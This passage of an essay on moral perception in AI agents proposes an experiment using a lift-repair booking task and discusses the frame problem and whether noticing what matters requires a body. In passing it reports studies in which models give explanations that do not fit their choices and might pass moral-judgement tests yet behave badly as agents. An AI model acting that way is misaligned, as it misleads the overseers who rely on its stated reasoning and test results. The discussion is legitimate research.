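A prompt can raise a model's score without helping it notice anything. It may steer the model toward the kind of answer that scores well under the answer key, as asking it to imagine ordinary reasons for cutting children's hair probably does. Or it may make the model write more, which gives it more chances to mention something the marker is counting.

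An experiment could separate these effects by giving matched pairs of routine tasks to agents, which are models that can take actions such as searching records and sending emails. For example, an agent has to book a lift repair in a block of flats. In one version, the tenant list includes a wheelchair user on the fourth floor. In the other, she lives on the ground floor and can leave without the lift. The manager's instructions don't mention her in either version.

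Some runs would get only the instructions. Others would also get a request for alternatives, a request for other people's viewpoints, or an equally long request about technical details. The researchers would keep the written reasoning the same length in every run. They would also avoid the word "moral", which appears in Ma's first prompt. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found that the features it located inside 14 models responded mostly to the word "morally" rather than to what the phrases were about.

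The researchers would record separately whether the agent found out about the tenant, what it booked and how many problems it invented:

| If the prompt mainly produces | The results should show |
|---|---|
| More noticing | The agent finds the tenant more often than with the technical prompt, and changes the booking only when she lives upstairs |
| Better agreement with the key | It makes the expected booking more often, without finding her more often |
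| Longer answers | It does no better than with the technical prompt once the length is the same |

To test whether the agent used what it found, the researchers could delete the tenant from its notes before it made the booking. If it still chose the same day, finding her had made no difference to the choice. This test would help because a model's explanation of its choice can be misleading. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), 13 models gave nearly identical kinds of moral explanation for six different dilemmas, and some chose actions that didn't fit their explanations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the related worry that a model could do well on a test of moral judgement and still behave badly as an agent.

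To catch omissions the designers haven't noticed, other people, including tenants, should choose what the instructions leave out.

### Whether rules can capture relevance

Booking a lift repair changes some things and leaves countless others unchanged. An agent that checked them all would never finish, but to skip the irrelevant ones, it seems to need a way to recognise them without examining each one. Researchers call this the frame problem, or the relevance problem.

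Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons argue in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009) that the frame problem supports the view that exceptionless principles can't fully capture morality, and that people don't need such principles to master it. The lift example shows why this is plausible. A programmer might give the agent a rule to check for tenants who can't use the stairs and to ignore the engineer's name. But the name matters if the engineer is the former husband of a tenant who has a court order against him. The programmer could add an exception for court orders, but there would always be another case the rule didn't cover. People manage without a complete list of exceptions, much as the children McDowell describes learn kindness without a formula.

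This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to program an agent with a complete set of moral rules. *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism* (Beavers, 2011) points to a moral frame problem for systems built on Kantian or utilitarian principles. The problem is less serious for language models, because nobody writes them a list of what is relevant. A computer runs a model by following exact rules, but those rules are for arithmetic, not for deciding which tenants matter. So even if Horgan and Timmons are right about principles, a model could still learn to recognise relevance from examples. Their argument does count against relying on a fixed list of imaginative questions, since nobody writing one could anticipate the engineer's former wife.

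### Feeling, a body and something to lose

Some philosophers think examples aren't enough, because what stands out to people depends on their being living creatures. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) describe human perception as organised from the standpoint of a body with feelings. They connect this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an *Umwelt*, the world as a species encounters it through what it can sense and do.

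This suggests how people avoid the frame problem. A woman with bad knees who hears that the lift will be off thinks of the stairs first because climbing them hurts, so she doesn't have to search through the consequences. This fits Hutton's view that emotions direct attention to what matters. Having a stake also helps, since a manager who will have to face a stranded tenant has a reason to keep checking after he has done what his job strictly requires. Language models have no bodies and don't have to face the people affected. Sel and colleagues named their method after the idea that people decide more responsibly when they bear the consequences, but their models only simulate being accountable.

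Functionalists reply that an agent only needs to find the right features reliably and use them. If an agent always checks whether anyone needs the lift, the tenant gets to her appointment, whatever the agent feels. We can't inspect other people's feelings either, so we judge their moral sensitivity largely by what they notice and do. Having a body and feelings can also make people overlook things. A manager who runs up the stairs every morning may never think about the lift, and people who felt for Sheri Summers moved her ahead of needier children.

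The two sides should expect different results in unfamiliar situations. If noticing requires feeling or a body, agents should fail when nothing they learned from text resembles the case. If they still notice what matters in such cases, the functionalists are right about noticing. Success wouldn't show that an agent cares about the tenant, or that it perceives anything as cruel in the narrow sense of moral perception. Freire and colleagues similarly distinguish describing a system "as if" it had goals from claiming that it understands or is morally competent. Beavers worries that judging machines by behaviour alone will make conscience seem unnecessary, though the tenant has a more immediate interest in whether somebody thinks of her before the lift is switched off.

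### Booking the lift repair

Suppose the manager writes, "Book the lift repair for the cheapest day next week and email the tenants." The cheapest day is Wednesday, when the repair would run from eight until six. The agent can read the tenant list, the calendar and the manager's inbox. Mrs Hall, who uses a wheelchair, lives on the fourth floor.

A well-trained agent may immediately think of people who can't use the stairs, as Joan notices the woman with the bags. If it doesn't, it could redescribe the task from "repair the lift" to "leave the upper floors without a lift for ten hours". The second description includes the people who live there, so the agent would check whether any of them depend on the lift.

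It could then imagine Wednesday from the position of someone who does. Mrs Hall might have to go out, or need a carer to bring up heavy equipment. These are guesses, so the agent should use them to decide what to ask her, and shouldn't put them in its plan as facts.

The agent could find the most useful question by asking which missing fact would change the booking, such as a hospital appointment on Wednesday. It could also imagine that the manager lived on the fourth floor and used a wheelchair, and ask whether he would still have mentioned only the price.

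Rehearsing the day hour by hour would reveal other things to check. If a driver comes for Mrs Hall at nine, the engineer could start at half past. If she returns at two, somebody has to find out whether the engineer can finish by then, and what will happen if he needs a part that won't arrive until Thursday.

The manager has filed several emails from Mrs Hall under "complaints". An agent might be tempted to leave them there, much as Murdoch's M could have kept her low opinion of her daughter-in-law. If the agent looked again, it might find that Mrs Hall had missed a hospital appointment during the last repair, which is a good reason to complain.

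None of this entitles the agent to search Mrs Hall's medical records or overrule the manager. An agent that notices an urgent need may still lack the authority to act on it. In one test in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), an engineer dealing with a chemical spill asks an agent to enter a code that its instructions forbid it to enter without a manager's approval. In Mrs Hall's case, the agent can hold the booking and ask the manager whether it may contact her first. It should also check that she has an email address, because otherwise she won't get the notice.
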